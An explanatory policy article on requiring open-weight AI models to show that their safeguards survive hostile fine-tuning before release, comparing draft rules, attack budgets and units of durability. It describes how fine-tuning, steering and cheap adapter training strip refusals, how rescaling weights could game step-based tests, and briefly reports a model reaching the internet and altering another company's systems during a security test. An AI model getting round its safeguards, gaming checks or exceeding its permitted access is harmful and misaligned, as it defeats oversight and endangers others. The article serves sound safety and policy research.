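# Requiring demonstrated tamper resistance before AI model weights are released

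## What would a tamper-resistance requirement ask of a developer?

Under a proposed tamper-resistance requirement, developers who want to publish an AI model for anyone to download would first have to show that its safeguards survive a stated amount of hostile modification. The rule would apply to models capable enough to help someone cause serious harm. Showing that the original model behaves well would not be enough, because an attacker can modify it before using it.

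The proposal concerns open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anyone can download such a model, study it, adapt it to a minority language or a specialist job, and run it without sending private data to a provider. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or an API (a channel for requests from other programs). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear fairly soon afterwards in a model that anyone can download.

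### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. The computer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Each round of adjustment is called a step, and the examples used to compute it are called a batch. A step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the slope of the error on that batch and *η*, the learning rate, scales the size of the change.

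Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples after the main training has finished. The procedure is the same whether a hospital uses medical notes or an attacker uses harmful instructions. It also needs much less text than the main training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, less than a thousandth of the original training text.

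Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which for the largest models takes many expensive chips and people who can run them. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an attacker might train two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two smaller tables contain about 131,000 numbers, under 1 per cent of the number in the original table. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) places adapter training within reach of a skilled developer with a single server, and full fine-tuning within reach of a professional team.

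Much of a closed model's protection is outside the weights. The provider screens requests and answers with separate filtering programs, watches for patterns of abuse, checks who its customers are and closes accounts. All of this depends on users reaching the model through the provider. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a private machine without the filters, a step that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers still have reason to ship filters with open weights, because filters prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated misuse. Hosted fine-tuning is a middle arrangement in which customers train a model that stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can still monitor them and cut them off.

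A tamper-resistance requirement therefore concerns safeguards inside the weights, which come in two main kinds. The first is refusal training, in which the developer teaches a model that has already learned hazardous material to decline requests for it. Further training can reverse this. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss close to zero without harming its general abilities. The second kind keeps the model from learning the material, usually by filtering hazardous documents out of the data before training begins. An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which is more work than undoing refusal training. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

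Nobody can recall weights after release. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can take a model down, but copies people have already downloaded will still work.

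### Five choices in one rule

A tamper-resistance requirement has to specify the capability that triggers it, the safeguard to be tested, the attack budget, the pass mark and the assessor. The following rule, its numbers and its exam are invented. The exam is multiple choice, with four options per question.

> A developer may not publish the weights of a language model that scores 60 per cent or more on the Reference Biology Exam without its safeguards, unless an accredited outside laboratory certifies that the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons resist tampering. The laboratory gives three experienced engineers the weights, six weeks and $50,000 of computing to attack the safeguards. Each attack may use up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and 100 million tokens. The model fails if any attacked version scores above 35 per cent on the exam and keeps at least 90 per cent of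 the original model's score on a test of general ability.

The trigger, or capability threshold, is a score of 60 per cent. A threshold of 40 per cent could subject a university's modest model to six weeks of attacks, while one of 80 per cent would leave some models untested that could help a determined novice. Tse and colleagues argue for a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed models of the same ability, because more people can modify an open-weight model and nobody supervises them.

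The words "without its safeguards" matter as much as the number. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, and a rule that measured models with their safeguards on would rarely apply to one that refuses well. The invented wording handles refusals, since a developer can test a copy saved before safety training. It works badly for data filtering, because a filtered model has no unguarded copy to test. Such a model scores low from the start and falls outside the rule, even if an attacker could later teach it the missing knowledge.

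The test covers only the safeguard against help with biological weapons, so a model could pass even if an afternoon of tampering would remove all its protection against writing attack software. The choice of safeguard also determines what the laboratory measures. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the obvious measure is the share it answers after tampering. For a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, it is an exam score, which the invented rule uses. A closed-book exam would miss the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found, so a drafter who cares about that weakness has to let the engineers give the model documents.

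The attack budget is the most complicated of the five because it can be measured in several ways. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort, and an attack can be large by one measure and small by another. They note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If one run costs $50, the invented rule's budget covers a thousand runs, so the cap on steps limits how far each attack goes, while the money limits how many variations the engineers can try. For a very large model, the money might run out before the steps do. The rule also covers only fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues would have a developer consider steering (changing a model's internal activations as it runs), pruning, merging with other models and several more kinds of interference, some of which need no training steps.

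Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so no capable model could pass a test with no limit on fine-tuning. But the limit applies only in testing. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Passing a 5,000-step test therefore does not show that the safeguards would survive longer training. The paper concludes that resistance to a fixed training budget should not count as durable protection.

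The budget should be based on the most capable attacker who is willing to share the modified model, rather than on the typical misuser, who has little money and no training in machine learning. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

The pass mark in the example has two parts. The first is a ceiling of 35 per cent on the biology exam, a little above the 25 per cent or so that guessing earns on a four-option paper. The second is that an attacked model counts against the developer only if it keeps at least 90 per cent of its general ability. *TamperBench* (2026), a system for comparing attacks and defences, likewise counts tampering as successful only when the safeguards weaken and general capability largely survives. Some defences work by making the model lose that capability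 under harmful training. However, the 90 per cent floor would also exclude an attacked model that scored 55 per cent on the biology exam and kept 85 per cent of its general ability, even though such a model might be good enough for someone planning an attack.

The test's difficulty depends on the assessor's skill, whatever the budget. A developer would receive the same certificate whether three mediocre engineers or three excellent ones had failed to break its safeguard. The assessor also needs the weights, because querying a model is not enough to show how it would behave once modified. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) rates audits with full access as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The developer would have to give its unreleased model to an outside body or, under a weaker rule, run the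 attacks itself and report the result.

A developer whose model failed the test couldn't release its weights, but the hypothetical rule wouldn't prohibit offering the model through a monitored API or to vetted researchers. Tse and colleagues would treat models in the middle of their three risk zones in roughly the same way.

### Two tests that sound alike

A durability test measures whether a safeguard survives tampering. A worst-case fine-tuning test assumes the safeguard may fail and measures how dangerous the model can become. The developer attacks its own model with the best methods it has, removing refusals and often adding specialist training, then compares the result with a capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss this way, assuming an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

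The two are easy to confuse because both involve hostile fine-tuning before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the gpt-oss exercise as an assessment of "tamper resistance", but the exercise removed the model's refusals almost completely. The result was reassuring because the model stayed below the level OpenAI classes as high risk even after its refusals were removed and it was retrained.

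A more recent release shows the same split. Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) states that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, tested their chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber abilities, and found them comparable to open-weight models already available. Inkling would fail a test of whether its refusals are durable. It passed the worst-case test by the company's chosen standard, which was that release would not add material risk beyond what others had already published. That standard loosens each time someone releases a stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up to a large one.

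A model can also pass the invented rule even though a well-funded group could make it dangerous. Suppose it scores 30 per cent on the imaginary exam after the laboratory's $50,000 attack, which is a pass, but 65 per cent after an attack costing several million. A model could also pass because the test left out a type of attack. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, so a model could pass a test of fine-tuning alone and still be vulnerable to the combination.

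| | Worst case stays below the danger threshold | Worst case reaches the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard survives the stated attack** | A model of modest ability that never learned the hazardous material | A model that holds against $50,000 of tampering and gives way to several million, or to documents in the prompt |
| **Safeguard fails** | Inkling: refusals come off, and the stripped model adds no material risk | A highly able model that knows the material and refuses only until someone retrains it |

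The table suggests a way to fix the invented rule. The rule's trigger was the exam score without safeguards, so it missed filtered models. The drafter could instead use a worst-case fine-tuning test as the trigger. That test would include an attempt to teach the model what the filter removed, so the rule would cover a filtered model that learned quickly. Models in the left-hand column could be released whether or not their refusals last. Only those in the right-hand column would need a durability test, to find out how much time, money and skill it would take to turn the published file into the dangerous version.

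A developer cannot assume that its next model will fall in the same category. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for testing open-weight models with and without adversarial pressure on their safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite that work as evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Thinking Machines expects that it will have to change its own approach as its models near the frontier.

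## Who has proposed such a requirement, and what do existing rules demand?

Six texts from 2024 to 2026 come close to requiring tamper resistance: a California bill that the governor vetoed, a European code of practice, a draft American guideline, two proposals for graded release, and a call to extend the US government's review of AI models to open weights. All six address tampering in some form, but none specifies how much tampering a safeguard must withstand.

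### The case for a release gate

A release gate is a rule that bars a developer from publishing a model's weights until a stated condition is met. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue in *Beyond the Binary* that release should depend on demonstrated safety, mainly because nobody can undo a release. They add that licences are a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one for military purposes.

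A mistaken release is also permanent, but a company that keeps a model closed can still open it next year. Waiting therefore means losing only some months of the benefits of openness.

Before release, a developer can attack its own model and, if the safeguards fail, retrain it or hold it back. Once the model is published, far more outsiders can test it than any one company employs, which Tse and colleagues count among the benefits of openness. But the developer can then correct a flaw only in a new version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

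Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. But they argue that without systematic testing, such misuse might be the first sign that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

The argument about incentives is more specific to safeguards. Durable protection costs money, and a developer who pays for it competes with others who don't. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of OpenAI delaying gpt-oss for extra safety tests, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The same writers warn in *Beyond the Binary* that developers may leave protective techniques unused without stronger incentives or clearer norms. If release required demonstrated tamper resistance, a company that wanted to publish a capable model would need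 a safeguard that lasts, and a research group that had one would find customers.

The claim that demand would speed up research is harder to support than the point about permanence, because it holds only if there is a workable method to find. Özcan and colleagues describe the leading candidates as early-stage and uncertain. If no method works, the requirement would stop releases without creating a market for safeguards. Özcan and colleagues accept that consequence, writing that a model "must not be released at all" if its developer cannot release it safely. They also think a requirement could protect openness, because one serious misuse might turn the public against open-weight models altogether.

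Permanence and timing justify careful testing before any release, but a worst-case fine-tuning test could meet that need. They support adding a durability test only for models that fail the worst-case test.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing the model and its derivatives. The protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards.

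Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or enable a critical harm.

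The bill did not specify how many fine-tuning steps or how much money the tests should allow an attacker. It set a legal standard instead, and a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. One relevant consideration was how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with comparable models. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore have argued that those companies' safeguards were weak too, although the bill made clear that such comparisons were not conclusive.

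The consequences were much more definite. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that took $150 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Courts could also issue injunctions. The bill required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies, so the law could prevent harm from an open-weight model only up to the decision to release it.

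The bill used two other figures, 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, to decide who was responsible for a model after somebody else fine-tuned it, not to set an attack budget. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computation, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. A smaller fine-tune was apparently meant to produce a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. This alarmed open-source developers. thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, and the law firm Foley & Lardner both explain the computing threshold this way.

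The enrolled text, the version both houses passed, doesn't quite achieve that. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy trained further with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Taken literally, this means the fine-tuning has to stay within the computing limit but go over the cost limit. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10²⁵, and only runs between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a derivative. The clause would not have covered a model whose refusals someone had removed for $200. The legal blog Inside Global Tech reads the clause as requiring at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the words "not exceeding" in the enrolled text rule that out.

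The literal result is so strange that it was probably a drafting error. Even read literally, the bill would not have excluded cheap tampering entirely, because the developer's tests still had to address post-training modifications of every kind. The apparently intended meaning would not have produced a sensible attack budget either. At the same prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $30 million, far more than an attacker needs to remove a model's refusals.

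An earlier version of the bill was more direct. It counted a model as having a hazardous capability even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This wording would have made a worst-case fine-tuning test almost unavoidable, because a developer could hardly have ruled out such a capability without trying to produce it.

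The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so no court had to interpret it. California's next attempt, SB 53 of 2025, focused on disclosure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 required large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but set no particular standards for what they disclose.

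### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help them comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that between five and fifteen companies would be affected.

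The chapter covers tampering by requiring safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means getting around a safeguard with a cleverly written prompt. How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the company will release the model, so a developer who intends to publish the weights should have to show more resistance to fine-tuning than one who offers only an API.

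An appendix applies the same idea to testing, requiring developers to test their safeguards under attack as thoroughly as their safety argument requires. A company that relies on refusals to keep its model safe must therefore test whether they withstand attacks, but one that says its model would be harmless even without refusals can test them less.

The chapter sets no fixed attack budget. The company's testers must be at least as skilled as the misusers in its own risk scenarios, so the company has considerable influence over how hard the test is. A scenario about a lone amateur leads to a much easier test than one about a professional team that removes a model's safeguards and shares the result. The chapter also gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, but that includes the time needed to design, run and analyse them.

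The chapter's rules on protecting weights from theft describe a group of attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Those rules stop applying once a company publishes the weights. A signatory might therefore defend its weights against such a group and then publish them, and the chapter gives no corresponding figure for what its safeguards must withstand after release.

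Signatories also define their own measurable levels of risk, based on what a model can do, and justify which levels they consider acceptable. They must include a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before putting the model on the market. The listed remedies include withdrawing or recalling a model, but neither would remove copies on other people's computers.

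Companies must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office could enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

The test for who is responsible for a modified model is looser than California's. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule is useful when a legitimate company adapts a model, but it's unlikely to deter criminals.

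### NIST's draft guideline

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), and accepted comments until 15 March. The guideline rested partly on an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

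The draft covers large models that either have dangerous abilities or could easily be modified to have them. Training a model to refuse would not exempt it.

The advice on red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, is the most useful part for anyone drafting a durability test. A developer should compare its red team's skill, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. If the team has less, the developer should make up the difference, for example by giving it more access to the model or breaking a hard task into easier pieces. The developer should also find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. If the team fails through the API but succeeds with the weights, that is important evidence about whether to publish them.

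The draft recommends recording who was on the team, what resources they had and how long they worked. A developer that followed this advice would have a written attack budget for its own test, but two developers could choose very different budgets and both follow the guideline.

An appendix to the draft suggests training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards. The draft also warns that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging whether they work well enough in real conditions, which may help explain why it sets no pass mark. Each organisation compares the remaining risk with its own tolerance, preferably with a margin of safety. If the risk is too high, the developer should decide whether to change or delay the release.

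### Tiers and zones

*Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, goes further than the guideline in calling for enforceable standards. Under its scheme, most models could still be fully open. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value might be released only to researchers with verified credentials, as happens with sensitive medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with a model in a controlled environment without receiving its weights. The most dangerous models would stay closed.

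Özcan and colleagues want "concrete, testable safety criteria" for these decisions but do not supply them. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, partly because formal international standards take too long. They discuss the removal of safeguards at length and name several techniques that might resist it, but do not say how much resistance would move a model from one tier to another.

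The November 2026 framework from Tse and colleagues describes the test in more detail. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own advanced models. The framework is voluntary, but its advice would apply to Z.AI's releases.

It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that somebody has maliciously fine-tuned. The developer can publish the weights.
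- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers, or offer it through an API while it considers publishing the weights.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a "red line", such as a specified level of biological or cyber risk. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

The green zone works much like a worst-case fine-tuning test, which Tse and colleagues consider necessary before open release. Durability matters most in the yellow zone, where many of the usual precautions depend on controlling access to the model.

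The framework still sets no numerical budget for attackers. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and want developers to measure what the strongest group could get out of a model. They describe that group as having money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team, which for a large company could mean many millions of dollars.

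The boundary between zones is also a matter of judgement, which depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders, for instance, could make a given level of biological ability more tolerable. Considering these factors makes sense for assessing risk, since a model does not cause an epidemic by itself. But it also makes the result hard to check, because two developers could get the same test scores and disagree about how well prepared the world is.

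Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is an example of the staged approach. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave Z.AI time to find problems while it could still withhold the weights, but a staged release doesn't in itself show that the safeguards would survive tampering.

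### Extending the US government's review

By August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models, which apparently excluded open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that the exclusion made no sense. MacCarthy wanted the administration to include open-weight models at once and Congress to make the review permanent and compulsory later. Under this proposal, models that failed the review would be banned.

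One example was Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason why that should mean a lighter test.

One objection is that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless if an attacker can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from a closed model, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is persuasive for accidents like Meta's, because most users will run a model more or less as they received it, and a review of the released version could catch dangerous behaviour.

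The argument is less persuasive for deliberate misuse, because the provider of a closed model can still supervise fine-tuning on its own computers. To address deliberate misuse of open weights, the review would need either a durability test or a worst-case fine-tuning test, and MacCarthy specifies neither.

The article is much clearer about the consequences of a US ban. It could apply to the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run models, so MacCarthy expects the ban to push dangerous models out of ordinary commercial use even if some copies survived. Regulating models and users outside US jurisdiction would require cooperation with other countries, especially China. For leverage, the US could make compliance with its safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market.

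### How the texts compare

None of the six texts, including the two from 2026, sets a numerical attack budget for tampering. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models did not yet exist either. The texts use figures for other purposes, such as defining which models a law covers, who is responsible for a fine-tuned copy, and how capable a thief a company should prepare for.

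| Text and status | Does it name tampering? | Attack budget | Pass mark | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature: SB 1047 (2024), vetoed | Yes, including fine-tuning and removal of safeguards | None | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No release; civil penalties for some violations |
| European Commission: Code of Practice (2025), voluntary | Yes, "fine-tuning attacks" | No figure; testers must match the misusers in the company's scenarios | The company's own risk levels, with a safety margin | No release until the risk is acceptable |
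| U.S. AI Safety Institute: NIST AI 800-1 (2025), voluntary draft | Yes, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards | No figure; developers compare the red team's resources with an attacker's | The developer's own risk tolerance | Developer considers changing or delaying release |
| Özcan and colleagues: *Beyond the Binary* (2025), proposal | Yes, including fine-tuning and jailbreaking | None | None yet; safety institutes would develop thresholds | Restricted access or no release |
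| Tse and colleagues: open-weight framework (2026), voluntary | Yes, with a long list of methods | No figure; four types of attacker | Overall judgement, with red lines for specific dangers | Restricted or staged release in yellow; suspension in red |
| MacCarthy: wider US review (2026), opinion article | Yes, as an objection to reviewing open weights | None | None stated | Ban |

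## In what units can durability be measured?

A drafter who wants to specify the missing attack budget first has to choose what to count, such as training steps, text, computation, working time or money.

### A definition that works with any unit

Let *w* be the released weights and *a*(*w*) the model that results from an attack *a*. A safeguard is durable to a budget *B* if, for every attack in a stated class that costs at most *B*,

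> *H*(*a*(*w*)) ≤ *h*, or *U*(*a*(*w*)) < *u* × *U*(*w*).

*H* is harmful performance and *h* is the pass mark. *U* is general ability and *u* is the share of it that an attacked model must keep, which was 0.9 in the invented rule. The formula means that no attack within the budget produces a model that is both dangerous and still capable. A safeguard's durability is the smallest budget with which an attack can succeed.

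A statement of durability has to include the class of attacks considered. Adding another kind of attack can lower the cost of the cheapest successful attack but never raise it, so a safeguard that survives $10,000 of fine-tuning might be defeated for almost nothing once the class includes steering. The cost should also include failed attempts, so if an attacker finds a working recipe on the fortieth try, all forty tries count.

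The condition on general ability excludes attacks that wreck the model. When *TamperBench* searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without such a condition, full fine-tuning produced a model that complied with harmful requests but probably couldn't have helped anyone much, since its score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. MMLU-Pro alone may be too narrow a check, though. Across the attacks the paper compared, changes in MMLU-Pro scores tracked changes in mathematics and conversation fairly well, but were uncorrelated with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A rule about biological weapons should probably measure retained biology skills separately.

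*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines tamper resistance as the fewest training steps that any attack in a stated family needs to bring the model's average error on harmful examples below a threshold. The definition can also include a limit on how much general ability the model loses.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) aimed to make released models so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. It distinguished two measures of the attacker's advantage. When data is scarce, the measure is how much better the attacker does with the released model than with a randomly initialised one, given the same few examples. When data is plentiful, it is how much computation the released model saves in reaching a given level of performance.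 A saving of zero would mean that the release had given the attacker no help, which can't be determined from a budget in steps or dollars. The paper's experiment, on a very small language model, used only the first measure.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which Rosati also worked on, distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of training takes the model past the harm threshold, from weak resistance, where doing so takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The definition above describes weak resistance but does not specify the unit. The paper adds that a defended model should remain about as good at harmless tasks as an undefended one. This condition is needed because *u* compares the attacked model only with the model as released, so a defence that ruined the model before release could pass easily. The paper also requires the defence to work against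 harmful examples the developer never saw, and considers it desirable but optional that the model stay easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes.

### Steps

Researchers most often report durability in steps, which are hard to compare because a step can use one example or thousands. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for about 10,000 steps, each using 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. The same researchers used about 4.2 million tokens per step when they first trained their models. At that batch size, the whole attack would have taken 73 steps.

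Rankings by step count are unreliable because batch sizes differ. In a comparison of earlier tests that O'Brien and colleagues compiled, Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps and Tamirisa and colleagues only 500. But Łucki and colleagues trained on one example at a time, so their test processed at most 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues used batches of up to 128, so theirs may have processed as many as 64,000.

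How much a training step changes a model also depends on the learning rate. *TamperBench* searches over rates from one millionth to one thousandth. A thousand steps at the bottom of that range might change a model far less than a few dozen steps at a higher rate.

Rosati and colleagues found that the number of steps can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, behaves identically with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as with *a* = 8 and *b* = 1/8, since the product is 1 in both cases. But a small training step changes the product in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for the first version and about 64 for the second, so the second version learns about 32 times as fast at first.

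Language models contain pairs of weight tables that someone can rescale in a single pass, without any training. Rosati and colleagues did this to a small model from which they had removed an ability. Recovering the ability took 280 training steps before the rescaling and 25 after it, with the same batches of data and the same set of learning rates to choose from. They compared only one run without rescaling and one with it.

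They also rescaled the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues to make it learn more slowly. The median number of steps it needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy on its biology training questions rose from 125 to 225. The filtered model, left as released, needed 150. Rescaling therefore reversed the ranking without removing any knowledge from the unfiltered model. The runs lasted at most 293 steps and used a basic training method, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps or with the methods attackers usually prefer.

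Still, a rule that measures durability in training steps would be easy to game. A developer could rescale the weights to pass the test, then publish the model even though an attacker could undo the rescaling in minutes. Rosati and colleagues conclude that any guarantee has to hold for the fastest-training version of the model that an attacker can easily reach. At a minimum, a laboratory that reports steps should also report the batch size, learning rate, training method and number of settings it tried.

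### Examples and tokens

Measuring durability by the amount of fine-tuning text, rather than the number of steps, removes the dependence on batch size. It also comes closer to measuring something an attacker might lack. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, computing power and expertise to run thousands more, so good data may be harder to obtain.

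However, an attacker can train on the same text more than once, so they may need to collect less text than they process. The 305 million tokens in that attack came from two passes through about 150 million tokens of scientific papers. A rule should specify whether it limits the tokens processed or the tokens collected.

Neither number measures how hard the text was to get. O'Brien and colleagues took their attack data from biology, chemistry and cyber datasets and exams, and they cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating them. An attacker today doesn't have to pay that, because the biology collection consists of published papers and its creators share it with people who register. Another attacker might need laboratory know-how that nobody has written down, yet a million tokens of either would count equally towards the budget.

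More data also has diminishing value for some attacks. *TamperBench* compared adapter training on 64 harmful examples with training on 3,000, using Llama 3.1 8B. The best harmfulness score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that allows attackers 3,000 examples would be barely stricter than one that allows 64 if the safeguard is based on refusals, but the difference could be decisive if the model never learned the material. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining data is a meaningful bottleneck.

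### Computation

The number of arithmetic operations is the best unit for comparing attacks of different kinds. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks that use prompts rather than tampering, argues for this unit. The time an attack takes can vary by orders of magnitude with the chip and the software, but the number of operations stays the same. Counting operations also gives a single scale for training steps, calls to a second model that helps the attacker, and calls to a model that judges the results.

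An operation count can also capture defences that a step count misses. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes restructuring a model so that running it takes almost no extra computation but training it takes much more. The paper estimates that an attacker needs at least 6.4 times as many operations to reach the same quality. Part of that increase comes from recomputing intermediate results, which raises the work from 6 to 8 operations per weight per token without changing the number of steps.

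Computation is also an incomplete measure of durability. Steering can remove a refusal with hardly any computation, so the number of operations is a poor measure of resistance to it. Operation counts also leave out memory. A large model may need dozens of chips just to hold its weights, even if the attack itself is short.

### Working time and skill

A novice and a specialist can use the same number of operations and get very different models. The specialist chooses better data, recognises a failed run early and knows which settings to change. None of the units discussed so far measures this difference in skill.

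Most of the labour comes before the first successful run, in assembling data, getting the software to work and finding a good setting. After that, a longer attack mainly takes more computer time. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends two eight-hour days preparing, the labour costs $1,600. Extending the run from 1,000 steps to 10,000 might then add less than $200, as the calculation below suggests. A safeguard that resists ten times as many steps therefore doesn't make the attack ten times as expensive.

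Working time is the measure most likely to fall when someone publishes better tools. The *TamperBench* software, for example, can search many attack settings from one script. Skill is even harder to express as a number, although smartcard certifiers combine it with time, knowledge, access and equipment in an attack-potential score.

### Converting steps into dollars

Money can cover chips, data and wages together, which makes it the easiest unit for a policymaker to interpret. It's also the least stable because computing gets cheaper over time, so a budget in dollars needs a date.

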